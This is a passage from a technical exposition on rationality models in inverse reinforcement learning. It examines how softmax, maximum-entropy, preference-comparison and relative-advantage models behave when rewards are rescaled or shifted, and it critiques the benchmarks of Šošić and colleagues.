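The maximum causal entropy model is the version of softmax in which the agent earns a bonus for randomness and takes future bonuses into account when it plans. Its Q-values, usually called soft Q-values, satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

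The agent then chooses by a softmax over these values. In a task that never ends, a reward offset raises all of them equally and cancels in the softmax, so the model is invariant to offsets. Zhu and colleagues show that changing the reward's scale is equivalent to changing beta in this model too, so it is not invariant to scale.

This model can fail worse than the ordinary softmax model, because doubling the rewards can change which action is most likely, which never happens with ordinary softmax. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with beta at 1 and no discounting. Door A leads to a room with one exit, worth 1. Door B leads to a room with two exits, each worth 0.5. The room behind A has a soft value of 1, and the room behind B has a soft value of 0.5 + log 2 = 1.19, where log 2 is the bonus for choosing between two exits. The agent takes door B 54.8 per cent of the time. Doubling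 the rewards raises the soft value to 2 behind A but only to 1.69 behind B, because the bonus doesn't increase, so the agent now takes door A 57.6 per cent of the time.

This sensitivity to scale extends beyond the example. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so two reward functions produce the same behaviour only if they differ by a change that shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. Doubling the reward does this only if the agent was already indifferent between all its actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a stronger result for rewards that depend only on the state. Under a condition on the transitions, behaviour determines such a reward up to an additive constant. The three-by-three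 board meets this condition, so adding a constant is the only change to such a reward that leaves the model's behaviour on that board the same.

An older version of the model applies the softmax to whole trajectories. As described in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), each trajectory from the start state has a probability proportional to exp(its total reward). The formula has no beta, so the scale of the reward alone determines how reliably the agent chooses high-reward trajectories. The model is therefore not invariant to rescaling the reward.

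The maximum entropy model is invariant to adding a constant to every reward only if all trajectories are equally long, because otherwise the constant doesn't cancel. In the earlier example, an agent can leave a building by a one-step path worth 5 or a three-step path worth 6, and it takes the three-step path with a probability of 73.1 per cent. Subtracting 1 per step makes the totals 4 and 3, and the probability falls to 26.9 per cent. The algorithm in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accepts demonstrations of different lengths, so anyone using it on such data has to decide whether to keep adding the constant at each step after the agent has left.

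The table gives choice probabilities in per cent. The first four rows use the Q-values of 10, 8 and 5, the fifth uses doors A and B, and the last uses the short and the long path out of the building.

| Model | Original reward | Rewards doubled | Minus 1 per step | Scale | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, beta = 1 | 87.6, 11.8, 0.6 | 98.2, 1.8, <0.1 | 87.6, 11.8, 0.6 | Fails | Passes |
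| Optimal agent | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | Passes | Passes |
| Errs 10% of the time | 90, 5, 5 | 90, 5, 5 | 90, 5, 5 | Passes | Passes |
| Proportional to Q-value | 43.5, 34.8, 21.7 | 43.5, 34.8, 21.7 | 0, 28.6, 71.4 | Passes | Fails |
| Maximum causal entropy, beta = 1 | 45.2, 54.8 | 57.6, 42.4 | 45.2, 54.8 | Fails | Passes |
| Softmax over trajectories | 26.9, 73.1 | 11.9, 88.1 | 73.1, 26.9 | Fails | Fails if lengths differ |

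Of these six models, only the two that ignore the size of mistakes pass on both scale and offset.

### Comparisons between trajectory segments

An observer can also learn what people want by showing them two short stretches of behaviour, called trajectory segments, and asking which they prefer. The usual model gives each segment a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

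$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_1-\text{score}_2)}}$$

This is a softmax with two options and beta at 1. The standard score is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose regret instead, which measures how far the segment falls short of optimal behaviour. A segment's regret is the negated sum of its actions' advantages, and people tend to prefer the segment with less regret. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return, which is the summed reward plus the person's estimate of the reward that will follow the segment.

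Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, without discounting. In the first segment it goes from three steps away to one step away, and in the second it goes from three steps away to five. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50–50 split. The first segment has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that 98.2 per cent of people prefer the first segment. If the person estimates the values of the end states accurately, the bootstrapped returns are −2 − 1 = −3 and −2 − 5 = −7, so the bootstrapped-return model also predicts 98.2 per cent.

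If the rewards and the person's estimates of future reward both double, the difference between the scores doubles in all three models, so none of them is invariant to scale. Knox and colleagues leave beta out of their learning algorithms because scaling the reward has the same effect as changing beta. They note an exception for algorithms that also optimise another objective, which rescaling the reward could disturb.

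### Where summed reward fails to identify the reward

The summed-reward model passes the test for offsets when it should not. If two segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises both scores equally and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But in a task that can end early, the constant may change what the agent should do. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. If the reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same preferences between segments of equal length, so the observer cannot learn from even infinitely many such comparisons whether the person wants the agent to reach the goal or avoid it.

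In their experiments on grid worlds with episodes that end, the summed-reward model performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they added a workaround. They suggest this may be part of why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

The regret model's predictions change with the constant when the constant changes which action is better. For example, suppose two one-step segments start next to the goal and the discount factor is 0.9. In one segment the agent enters the goal, and in the other it bumps into a wall and stays put. At −1 per step, entering has a Q-value of −1 and bumping has a Q-value of −1.9, so the regret model predicts that 71 per cent of people prefer entering. At +1 per step, entering is worth 1 and bumping is worth 10, because the agent can collect rewards forever, and the prediction falls to about 0.01 per cent. The summed-reward model predicts 50 per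 cent in both cases.

Knox and colleagues prove that summed reward can fail in two other situations. One is when choices have no noise, so people always choose the segment with the higher score. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person comparing single outcomes prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. These comparisons show the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are, and the better action depends on those distances.

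The missing information can be recovered from noise, because the frequency of a mistake depends on how close two scores are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with softmax noise, a known beta and unlimited data, comparisons between segments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. This includes the constant, which can be recovered by comparing segments of different lengths. They caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If beta is unknown, the comparisons still determine the reward up to its scale, which is enough to choose between the safe and the risky action.

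The remaining failure occurs when each segment is a single step. The summed reward is then the immediate reward, so the discount factor does not affect the predictions. The observer cannot tell how much the person cares about later rewards, although this can change the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known application of learning from preferences, fine-tuning language models, uses segments of length 1.

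They also prove that the regret model avoids all three failures, even without noise. But they count a reward function as identified if it has the same optimal policies as the true one in the task at hand. This is a weak standard for an observer trying to understand what a person wants, as the example of the walled-off corner showed.

### Regret, beliefs and constants

Regret also depends on what the person believes about the task. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right. This person may prefer a segment in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that uses the regret model and is given the true layout will infer that something on the left is valuable. If it uses the bootstrapped return instead, it can attribute the preference to the person's estimate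 of future reward and leave the reward function unchanged.

Invariance to offsets helps make this separation possible. In their theory, the task never ends, and one can measure each reward relative to the long-run average that the person expects. Adding a constant to every reward raises that average by the same amount, so the relative rewards and the estimates based on them do not change. The model therefore passes the test for offsets even when the segments differ in length. Two people with the same goal but different beliefs may expect different averages, so their relative rewards can differ by a constant. Because the task never ends, this constant does not change which behaviour is better, and both people's choices reveal the same goal.

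Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a simulated five-by-five grid with two people who wanted a robot in the top-right corner. One of them believed the robot could walk through the walls. About 15,000 comparisons were enough to recover the shared reward function from either person with an error of roughly 0.1. They rescaled and shifted each learned reward function to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the error.

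| Score | Rewards doubled | Constant added, equal lengths, task never ends | Constant added, equal lengths, task can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Different | Same | Same, even if the optimal policy changes |
| Regret | Different | Same | Can differ |
| Bootstrapped return | Different | Same | Can differ, if the person's estimates include the constant |

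## Building in the invariance with relative advantages

A designer may want a rationality model that passes on both scale and offset but still treats small mistakes as likelier than large ones. Šošić and colleagues get this by rescaling the Q-values before they apply the softmax. For each state and each candidate goal, the procedure is:

1. Find the highest and the lowest Q-value in the state.
2. Subtract the lowest from every Q-value, so that the worst action scores 0.
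3. Divide every result by the range, which is the highest Q-value minus the lowest, so that the best action scores 1.
4. If all actions have the same Q-value, the range is 0 and division is impossible. Give every action the same score ε instead, where ε is any number above 0 and no greater than 1.
5. Apply the softmax to the scores.

The scores are the relative advantages. In symbols, with the maximum and minimum taken over all actions b in the state,

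$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a\mid g) = \frac{Q^*(s,a\mid g) - \min_b Q^*(s,b\mid g)}{\max_b Q^*(s,b\mid g) - \min_b Q^*(s,b\mid g)}, \qquad \pi^{\bullet}(a\mid s,g) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q^{\bullet}(s,a\mid g)\right)$$

The three actions in the earlier example have Q-values of 10, 8 and 5. Subtracting the lowest gives 5, 3 and 0, and dividing by the range of 5 gives relative advantages of 1, 0.6 and 0. If beta is log 100, or about 4.6, the softmax weights are 100 raised to each relative advantage, which gives 100, 15.8 and 1. Dividing by their sum of 116.8 gives probabilities of 0.856, 0.136 and 0.009. The action worth 8 is about 16 times as likely as the action worth 5, whereas a model with a fixed error rate makes them equally likely.

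One can also get the same scores by dividing the ordinary advantages (0, −2 and −5 here) by the range and adding 1.

The value of ε makes no difference when all actions have the same score, because the softmax then gives them equal probabilities whatever that score is. An agent that is indifferent between its actions therefore picks at random, as it does in the ordinary softmax model.

### Why the unit and the zero point cancel

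Replace the reward R with xR + y, where x is positive. In a task that never ends, every Q-value Q becomes xQ + k, where k = y/(1 − γ). Because x is positive, the best action is still the best and the worst is still the worst, so the highest and lowest Q-values change in the same way:

$$Q_{\max} \to xQ_{\max} + k, \qquad Q_{\min} \to xQ_{\min} + k$$

Putting the new values into the formula gives

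$$\frac{(xQ + k) - (xQ_{\min} + k)}{(xQ_{\max} + k) - (xQ_{\min} + k)}$$

The subtractions remove k from the top and the bottom:

$$\frac{x\,(Q - Q_{\min})}{x\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})}$$

The division then removes x, which leaves the original relative advantage:

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

If all actions tie under R, they also tie under xR + y, so step 4 applies in both cases. Both rewards therefore give the same scores and choice probabilities in every state. The argument also holds for rewards that depend on both the state and the action.

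The table follows the three actions through four versions of the reward, with γ at 0.9.

| Reward | Q-values | After subtracting the lowest | Range | Relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 8, 5 | 5, 3, 0 | 5 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| Doubled | 20, 16, 10 | 10, 6, 0 | 10 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| Minus 1 per step | 0, −2, −5 | 5, 3, 0 | 5 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| Doubled, minus 1 per step | 10, 6, 0 | 10, 6, 0 | 10 | 1, 0.6, 0 |

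The result is false when x is zero or negative. Šošić and colleagues stated it for all real x and y in an earlier draft, but restricted x to positive numbers in the later version.

The proof also requires the constant to be added at every step forever, including after the episode ends. In the earlier choice between entering a goal that ends the episode and bumping into a wall, entering has a relative advantage of 1 when the reward is −1 per step, but 0 when it is +1 per step. With beta at log 100, the predicted probability of entering falls from 99 to 1 per cent. If the extra 2 per step continues after the episode ends, entering is worth 19 and bumping is worth 18.1, so the relative advantage of entering is 1 again.

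Only the division adds an invariance that the softmax lacks. The softmax already cancels any constant added to the values of all actions in a state, so the probabilities would be the same without the subtraction. Subtracting the lowest Q-value is still useful because it puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It would also be essential in a model that made probabilities proportional to the scores, because adding a constant to every Q-value would otherwise change the probabilities.

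This gives another way to read the model. It is a softmax over ordinary Q-values in which beta is divided by the range:

$$\pi^{\bullet}(a\mid s,g) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}\; Q^*(s,a\mid g)\right)$$

For the three actions, the multiplier on the Q-values is 4.6/5 = 0.92. Doubling the rewards doubles the range and halves the multiplier to 0.46. An observer who uses the ordinary softmax model would have to make this correction by hand. The multiplier also differs from state to state because each state has its own range, so the model cannot represent an agent that takes more care in states where more is at stake. A model that divided by a single number for the whole task could represent such an agent.

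### Choosing beta

Relative advantages give beta a fixed meaning. The best action always scores 1 and the worst always scores 0, so the odds of choosing the best over the worst are

$$\frac{e^{\beta \cdot 1}}{e^{\beta \cdot 0}} = e^{\beta}$$

Šošić and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the odds first and setting beta to their logarithm. If an observer thinks the agent takes the best action 10 times as often as the worst, they set beta to 2.3. Odds of 100 to 1 give 4.6, and odds of 1,000 to 1 give 6.9. The same beta then expresses the same assumption in any task, except in states where all actions tie.

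At odds of 100 to 1, how often the agent picks a best action depends on how many actions there are and what they are worth. With two actions, it does so 99 per cent of the time. With the three actions above, the figure is 85.6 per cent, because the agent sometimes picks the action worth 8. With one best action and seven tied for worst, it is 100/107, or 93.5 per cent. An observer who has an overall error rate in mind should therefore compute the rate for some typical states before choosing beta.

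The corridor example shows the benefit of giving beta a fixed meaning. A step towards the agent's goal has a relative advantage of 1 and a step away has 0, whatever the goal is worth, so each step to the left multiplies the odds for the left goal by e^β. With beta at 1, seven steps left and one step right favour the left goal by about 400 to 1. These odds stay the same if the observer assigns a value of 10 to the left goal and 1 to the right, a change that reversed the conclusion under the ordinary softmax model.

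On the three-by-three board, doubling the goal's value raised the posterior for the top-right corner from 74 to 94 per cent under the ordinary softmax model. With relative advantages and odds of 10 to 1, the same two steps give a posterior of 86 per cent whether or not the goal's value is doubled.

### Goals near walls and near the end of the log

Šošić and colleagues had a further reason to rescale the Q-values, unrelated to the choice of units. They found that the ordinary softmax model favours some goals because of the layout of the task. Suppose an agent walks straight up a grid and the log ends before the agent reaches a clear destination. They expect an observer to conclude that the goal is probably in the upper part of the grid and close to the line of travel, with the probability falling off smoothly to either side. The softmax model instead gives high probabilities to the upper edge,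 the corners and squares just past the end of the path.

To explain this, they write the Q-value in terms of visits to the goal. When the only reward is C on the goal square g,

$$Q^*(s,a\mid g) = R_g(s) + \gamma\, C\; \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(g\mid s')\right]$$

ρ(g | s′) is the discounted number of times the agent is on the goal square if it starts from the next state s′ and acts optimally. This number is high if the goal is close, because time spent there sooner is discounted less. It is also high if the layout makes the goal easy to stay on. In the grid worlds, an agent on an edge or in a corner stays in place when it tries to move off the grid, so it can spend more time there than it could on an open square.

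Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values, so their conclusion that a softmax model favours any goal the agent would visit often is not quite right. In their extreme case, the agent ends up in the same final state whatever it does. All actions then have the same Q-value for any given candidate goal, so the softmax gives each action the same probability under every goal. The observer therefore learns nothing about the goal, whereas they claim that the model would assign a high likelihood to that final state as a goal.

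Frequent visits matter because they multiply the difference between a good step and a bad one, exactly as a larger C would. The bias towards walls is therefore another problem of scale, except that the layout, not the observer, sets the scale.

A long corridor makes this easy to compute. It has 21 squares, numbered 0 to 20, and the agent must step left or right at every time step. The goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. If the goal is square 20, the agent can stay there by bumping into the end wall, and being there is worth 10. If the goal is square 19, the agent has to step off and come back, so it collects the reward only every other step, and being there is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. At a distance of d steps from the goal, the difference in Q-value between stepping towards it and stepping away is

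$$1.9 \times 0.9^{d}\ \text{for square 20}, \qquad 0.9^{d}\ \text{for squares 1 to 19}$$

Suppose the agent walks straight from square 5 to square 10, where the log ends. The table gives the probability of those five steps under four candidate goals, with beta set to 1 in both models.

| Goal | Distance from the end of the log | Softmax on Q-values | Softmax on relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
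| Square 11 | 1 | 12.5% | 20.9% |
| Square 15 | 5 | 8.2% | 20.9% |
| Square 19 | 9 | 6.1% | 20.9% |
| Square 20 (end wall) | 10 | 9.1% | 20.9% |

The ordinary softmax model makes square 11 twice as likely as square 19, although an agent heading for either would make the same five steps. It also makes the end of the corridor 50 per cent more likely than the square beside it. With relative advantages, stepping right scores 1 and stepping left scores 0 for every goal to the right of square 10, so all of these goals fit the log equally well.

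Raising beta in the ordinary model does not solve the problem. With beta at 10, the end of the corridor (square 20) is still 29 per cent more likely to be the goal than square 19 after a flawless walk. A single mistake can reverse this bias. A step left from square 9 is about 12 times less likely if the goal is square 20 than if it is square 19, because the model assigns a lower probability of error to an agent heading for the wall.

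With relative advantages, the posterior still falls off to the sides of the agent's path, as Šošić and colleagues wanted, even among goals in roughly the right direction. On the three-by-three board, suppose the agent steps up from the centre and the odds are set at 10 to 1. The probability of this step is 77 per cent if the goal is the square directly above, but 45 per cent if it is the top-right corner, because going right would also have been a good way to reach the corner.

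Whether a bias towards nearby goals is a defect depends on the agent. Šošić and colleagues point out that a recording may stop before the agent arrives, so a goal's nearness to the last recorded square is no evidence that the agent was heading there. An observer who thinks nearby goals are likelier can build that into the prior. But if an agent is more careless when its goal is far away, the ordinary softmax model describes it better, and its steps towards a distant goal are weaker evidence of that goal.

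### Comparing the two posteriors on a grid

Šošić and colleagues compared the two models by computing each one's posterior over goals for the same short walk. The agent moves on a grid in eight compass directions, with some noise in where it lands. All its logged steps go upwards, and both models assume a single goal with a uniform prior. The researchers mapped the posteriors on an open grid with beta at 0.1, 1 and 10, and on a grid divided by walls into corridors with beta at 0.1.

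On the open grid, the ordinary softmax model put unreasonably high probability on edges, corners and squares near the end of the walk. Relative advantages reduced both effects and spread more of the probability along the continuation of the path. The difference was larger on the grid with walls, where the layout affects the agent's movement more. There, the normalised model gave high probability to every square in the three right-hand corridors, which Šošić and colleagues consider correct because a goal anywhere in those corridors explains the steps equally well.

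This comparison changes only the rationality model, so it is good evidence that normalising has the intended effect on the posterior. It is weaker evidence that the posterior is more accurate, because no agent with a known goal produced the walk and the researchers judged the result by their own intuition about where the probability should lie. They also coloured each map on its own scale, so readers can compare the shapes of two posteriors but not their heights.

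Using the same beta in both models also makes their maps harder to compare. With relative advantages, the three settings give odds of about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000 to 1 for the best action over the worst. In the ordinary model, the odds depend on the value of the goal and the agent's distance from it. Two maps with the same beta are therefore based on agents of different reliability, which may account for part of the visible difference between the maps. But this difference in reliability cannot explain the bias towards edges, because no single beta in the corridor example makes squares 19 and 20 equally likely after the same five steps.

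### The 2018 benchmarks

The other experiments by Šošić and colleagues test a complete method for finding subgoals, of which relative advantages are one part. The method builds on Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning (BNIRL), which Michini and How published in 2012. BNIRL divides a log into groups of steps, each with its own subgoal, without fixing the number of subgoals in advance. A step either joins an existing group, with a prior probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one. BNIRL uses the ordinary softmax model to measure how well a subgoal explains the steps in its group.

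This grouping rule ignores where and when the steps took place, so BNIRL easily mistakes a single slip for a change of plan. Šošić and colleagues replaced it with one that tends to group steps that are close together. One version of their method, ddBNIRL-S, measures closeness by the travel time between states, and the other, ddBNIRL-T, measures it by the time between steps. Both also use relative advantages.

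They first ran both versions on a task from Michini and How, a 20-by-20 grid with a wall of nine squares. Both found three subgoals and divided the path more smoothly than BNIRL did. For the part of the path that goes around the right end of the wall, the posterior was spread widely over the area above the wall but stopped abruptly on the left. This makes sense because an agent heading for the upper left would probably have gone around the left end.

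The next test used random decision problems with 100 states and 10 actions. In each problem, either 1, 10, 50 or all 100 states had a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the rest had none. A simulated expert chose the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chose a worse one at random. Each method reconstructed a policy from ten-step trajectories that recorded only the states. Šošić and colleagues scored each policy by how far its values fell short of the optimal ones, as a fraction of the optimal values, and averaged the scores over 100 runs.

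With few rewarded states, BNIRL and ddBNIRL-S both did much better than maximum-margin IRL, maximum entropy IRL and a method that copies the policy without inferring goals. With many rewarded states, BNIRL did much worse, but ddBNIRL-S still outperformed all the others. The researchers also tested an extended BNIRL that first infers the subgoals, then assigns each state to the subgoal of the nearest logged step. It did clearly worse than ddBNIRL-S, which they take as evidence that location should inform the inference itself.

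The simulated expert in this test makes mistakes at a fixed rate, regardless of how much reward each mistake loses. With ten actions, it picks the best one 81 times as often as any given alternative. Neither softmax model describes this expert exactly. But its reliability does not depend on the reward's scale or the expert's distance from a goal, so the test suits relative advantages better than one whose expert takes more care when more reward is at stake.

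In the robot experiment, people guided a KUKA robot arm by hand through eight drawing-like movements, such as Star, Hourglass and Tree. Šošić and colleagues divided the surface into one-centimetre squares, marked by hand where each segment of a movement ended, and measured how far each method's inferred subgoals were from these points. They took the median error for every movement because the hand-made labels are somewhat subjective around the moments when the subgoal changes. ddBNIRL-T reduced the error by more than 70 per cent on average compared with BNIRL, and in most cases its error was about the size of one square.

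In this experiment, only squares that the arm had visited could be subgoals. This rules out distant squares beyond the end of the path, which are the candidates that relative advantages are supposed to make easier to find.

In a final experiment, Šošić and colleagues used the random decision problems again, but let the method choose which state the expert should demonstrate next. They tried three ways of picking the state where the method was least certain, and over 200 runs the method learned faster with all three than with random choice. This suggests that the method's uncertainty estimates are useful, but the experiment did not include a version with ordinary Q-values for comparison.

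The table shows which parts of the method differ in each comparison.

| Comparison | Measure | Rationality model differs | Grouping of steps differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior maps for one walk | Visual judgement | Yes | No |
| Random problems, BNIRL against ddBNIRL-S | Loss of value | Yes | Yes |
| Robot arm, BNIRL against ddBNIRL-T | Distance to labelled subgoals | Yes | Yes |
| Random problems, chosen against random queries | Loss of value | No | No |

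Only the maps isolate the effect of relative advantages. Šošić and colleagues credit both the new rationality model and the new grouping for the gain in locating subgoals, but don't say how much each contributed. Two more runs on the robot data, one of BNIRL with relative advantages and one of ddBNIRL-T with ordinary Q-values, would have shown this.

The grouping is probably responsible for most of the gain in the random problems, which measure only prediction. Šošić and colleagues write that the flaws of the ordinary softmax model are "less critical" for predicting behaviour but "drastically affect" where the inferred subgoals lie. Relative advantages could therefore have contributed more in the robot experiment, which measures the subgoals' location, although the restriction to visited squares limits their effect there.

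### Later use

Few researchers seem to have adopted relative advantages. The University of Leoben's record of the paper by Šošić and colleagues lists three Scopus citations, and no published study seems to have tested the normalised model separately from the rest of their method.

Researchers who could have used relative advantages have kept the ordinary softmax model. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) compares a new method with a Bayesian IRL baseline that has a reward on the goal only, a discount factor of 0.9 and, by default, a noise parameter of 1. In this kind of set-up, the size of the goal reward determines how competent the agent seems. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) infers the intentions of several experts, with no limit on the number of intentions, and takes its softmax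 likelihood directly from Ramachandran and Amir.

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes another direction for subgoal work, a 2020 extension of BNIRL that also infers which parts of a demonstration are subject to local constraints.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses "statewise affine normalizations" to select one reward function from the many that produce the same softmax behaviour. They fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, for example by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Despite their similar-sounding name, these normalizations do not divide the rewards by their range, so they do not make a softmax model with a fixed beta invariant to scale.

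## What relative advantages lose

The case for absolute returns is that an agent should make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, so its error rates reflect what it values. In the softmax model with beta at 1, an agent with two actions takes the worse one 26.9 per cent of the time if it is worse by 1, and 0.7 per cent of the time if it is worse by 5. An observer can therefore infer the size of the gap from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues call this cardinal information, meaning how far apart the options are as well as which is better.

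The information is useful only to an observer with the right model of the mistakes. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), irrational behaviour sometimes helped an observer infer the reward, provided the observer knew the type and degree of irrationality. When the observer always assumed a softmax agent with a beta of 10, this wrong assumption harmed the inference far more than the irrationality did. In one grid world, a short-sighted agent headed for a reward at the bottom because it could not see as far as the one at the top. The softmax observer inferred that the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one.

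*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives softmax by assuming that a person tolerates some average shortfall from the best choice. The disagreement can be seen as one about whether this tolerance is fixed or scales with the stakes. Suppose the person has two actions and tolerates an average loss of 0.1 per choice. They can err 10 per cent of the time when an error means a loss of 1, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when it means a loss of 100. If they instead tolerate a loss of 1 per cent of whatever is at stake, they err 1 per cent of the time in both cases. Relative advantages describe the person with the proportional tolerance, but defenders of absolute returns think most agents are more like the person with the fixed tolerance.

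### When there are only two actions

With two actions, the better one always has a relative advantage of 1 and the worse one has 0, whatever the gap between them. The model becomes one with a fixed error rate. With odds of 100 to 1 for the best action over the worst, the rate is 1 per cent:

| Gap between the two Q-values | Errors, softmax with beta = 1 | Errors, relative advantages |
|---|---|---|
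| 0.1 | 47.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 100 | less than 10⁻⁴¹ % | 1% |

In a two-action state, the model can therefore make only three predictions: 99 to 1 for one action, 99 to 1 for the other, or 50–50 if they tie. Suppose the agent is a softmax agent with beta at 1 that prefers left by 1, so it goes left 73 per cent of the time. The 50–50 prediction fits this behaviour much better than 99 to 1 for left, which gives each step to the right a probability of only 1 per cent. With unlimited data, the observer concludes that the agent is indifferent. This happens whenever the agent chooses the less-preferred action more than 14.8 per cent of the time, which for this agent means any preference below 1.75. The observer also can't tell preferences above 1.75 apart by size, because the model predicts 99 to 1 for all of them.

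If every state has two actions, the choice probabilities show only which action is best in each state, or that the two tie. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any task with more than one state, this information is not enough to determine how a reward function ranks all possible policies.

A fixed error rate can also be correct, because a finger may hit the wrong key or a sensor may record the wrong move regardless of what was at stake. If 1 per cent of the entries in a log are wrong for this reason, an observer who uses softmax with beta at 1 will infer a gap of about 4.6 in every two-action state, even where the true gap is 100.

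To find out which kind of error they have, modellers can group the two-action states by stakes known from outside the model, such as a sum of money or the distance to a hazard. If mistakes are rarer where more is at stake, the assumption of a fixed error rate is wrong. Gaps taken from the fitted reward can't be used for this check, because the fit did not depend on their size.

### Near-ties

Relative advantages are the same for a gap of one billionth as for a gap of 100, so the agent is indifferent only at an exact tie. This is a problem in practice because Q-values are usually approximate, and a tiny numerical error can turn a tie into an apparent preference.

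Suppose a person has two equally good routes to work and takes the left one on 52 days out of 100. An observer compares two candidate reward functions, and numerical error puts the left route ahead by one billionth under candidate A and the right route ahead by one billionth under candidate B. If the model uses relative advantages and gives the better route odds of 100 to 1, it does so however small the lead. Each left turn then multiplies the odds for A by 100, and each right turn divides them by 100. With four more left turns than right turns, the log favours A by 100⁴, or 100 million to 1. The ordinary softmax model with beta at 1 leaves the odds at 1 to 1, to within a few billionths. A reward function under which the routes tie exactly would fit the log about 10⁶⁶ times better than A, but numerical error may leave no such candidate.

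A model that is invariant to scale must have some sudden jump of this kind. Skalse and Abate prove that if a rationality model is invariant to positive scaling and also continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the choice probabilities, then it predicts the same behaviour for every reward function. If a reward function is multiplied by 0.1, then by 0.01, and so on, the rewards approach 0 everywhere, but invariance keeps the choice probabilities the same. Continuity then requires these probabilities to equal the ones the model predicts when every reward is 0. This is true for any starting reward function, so the model predicts the same behaviour for all of them.

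The theorem requires a jump only at the reward that makes the agent indifferent to everything. Relative advantages also jump wherever all the actions in a single state are equally good, because they divide by a separate range in each state.

Continuous models have the opposite problem. Under softmax with beta at 1, a gap of one billionth moves the choice probabilities away from 50 per cent by less than a billionth. An agent with the reverse preference behaves almost identically, so a tiny error in the measured frequencies is enough to reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that under every continuous model, two reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders and yet produce arbitrarily similar policies. Requiring all candidate rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because adding potential shaping can bring a tiny reward up to that size without changing the agent's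 preferences between policies.

A modeller could treat any range below some cut-off as a tie. A cut-off in the reward's own units would destroy the invariance, because dividing all rewards by a large enough number would make every state a tie. Setting the cut-off as a fraction of the largest range in the task avoids this, but it brings back some of the bias towards nearby goals. In the long corridor, the gap between stepping towards a goal and stepping away from it was 0.9ᵈ at a distance of d steps. An agent 197 steps from its goal therefore faces a gap of about one billionth, and Šošić and colleagues wanted its steps to count as fully deliberate. With a cut-off of one millionth, the model would learn nothing from steps towards a goal more than 131 steps away.

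One can detect numerical error by solving the task again with higher precision, or with a different random seed, and checking whether the posterior changes. The states to check are those whose range is no larger than the solver's margin of error.

### Adding an action that nobody takes

Suppose an agent has two actions worth 10 and 9, and beta is log 100. The odds of the first action over the second are 100 to 1. Adding a third action worth 0 widens the range from 1 to 10, so the relative advantages become 1, 0.9 and 0. The odds of the first action over the second fall to 100^0.1, or about 1.6 to 1. The agent takes the new action only 0.6 per cent of the time, but the probability that it takes the action worth 9 rises from 1 to 38 per cent.

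| Q-values available | Odds of 10 over 9, relative advantages | Odds of 10 over 9, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10, 9.5, 9 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 1.6 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10, 9, −90 | 1.05 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 20, 10, 9 | 1.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Adding an action changes the odds between the existing ones only if it is the new best or worst, because otherwise the range stays the same. The list of actions is partly the modeller's choice. For example, a driver choosing between two lanes could also steer into the barrier, and a modeller may or may not include that option. Including it widens the range, so the model predicts that the driver will be almost indifferent between the lanes. Relative advantages remove the arbitrary choice of unit but make the predictions depend on the list of actions, which can be just as arbitrary.

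Softmax satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds of choosing one action over another do not depend on which other actions are available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this to R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, of which softmax is an instance.

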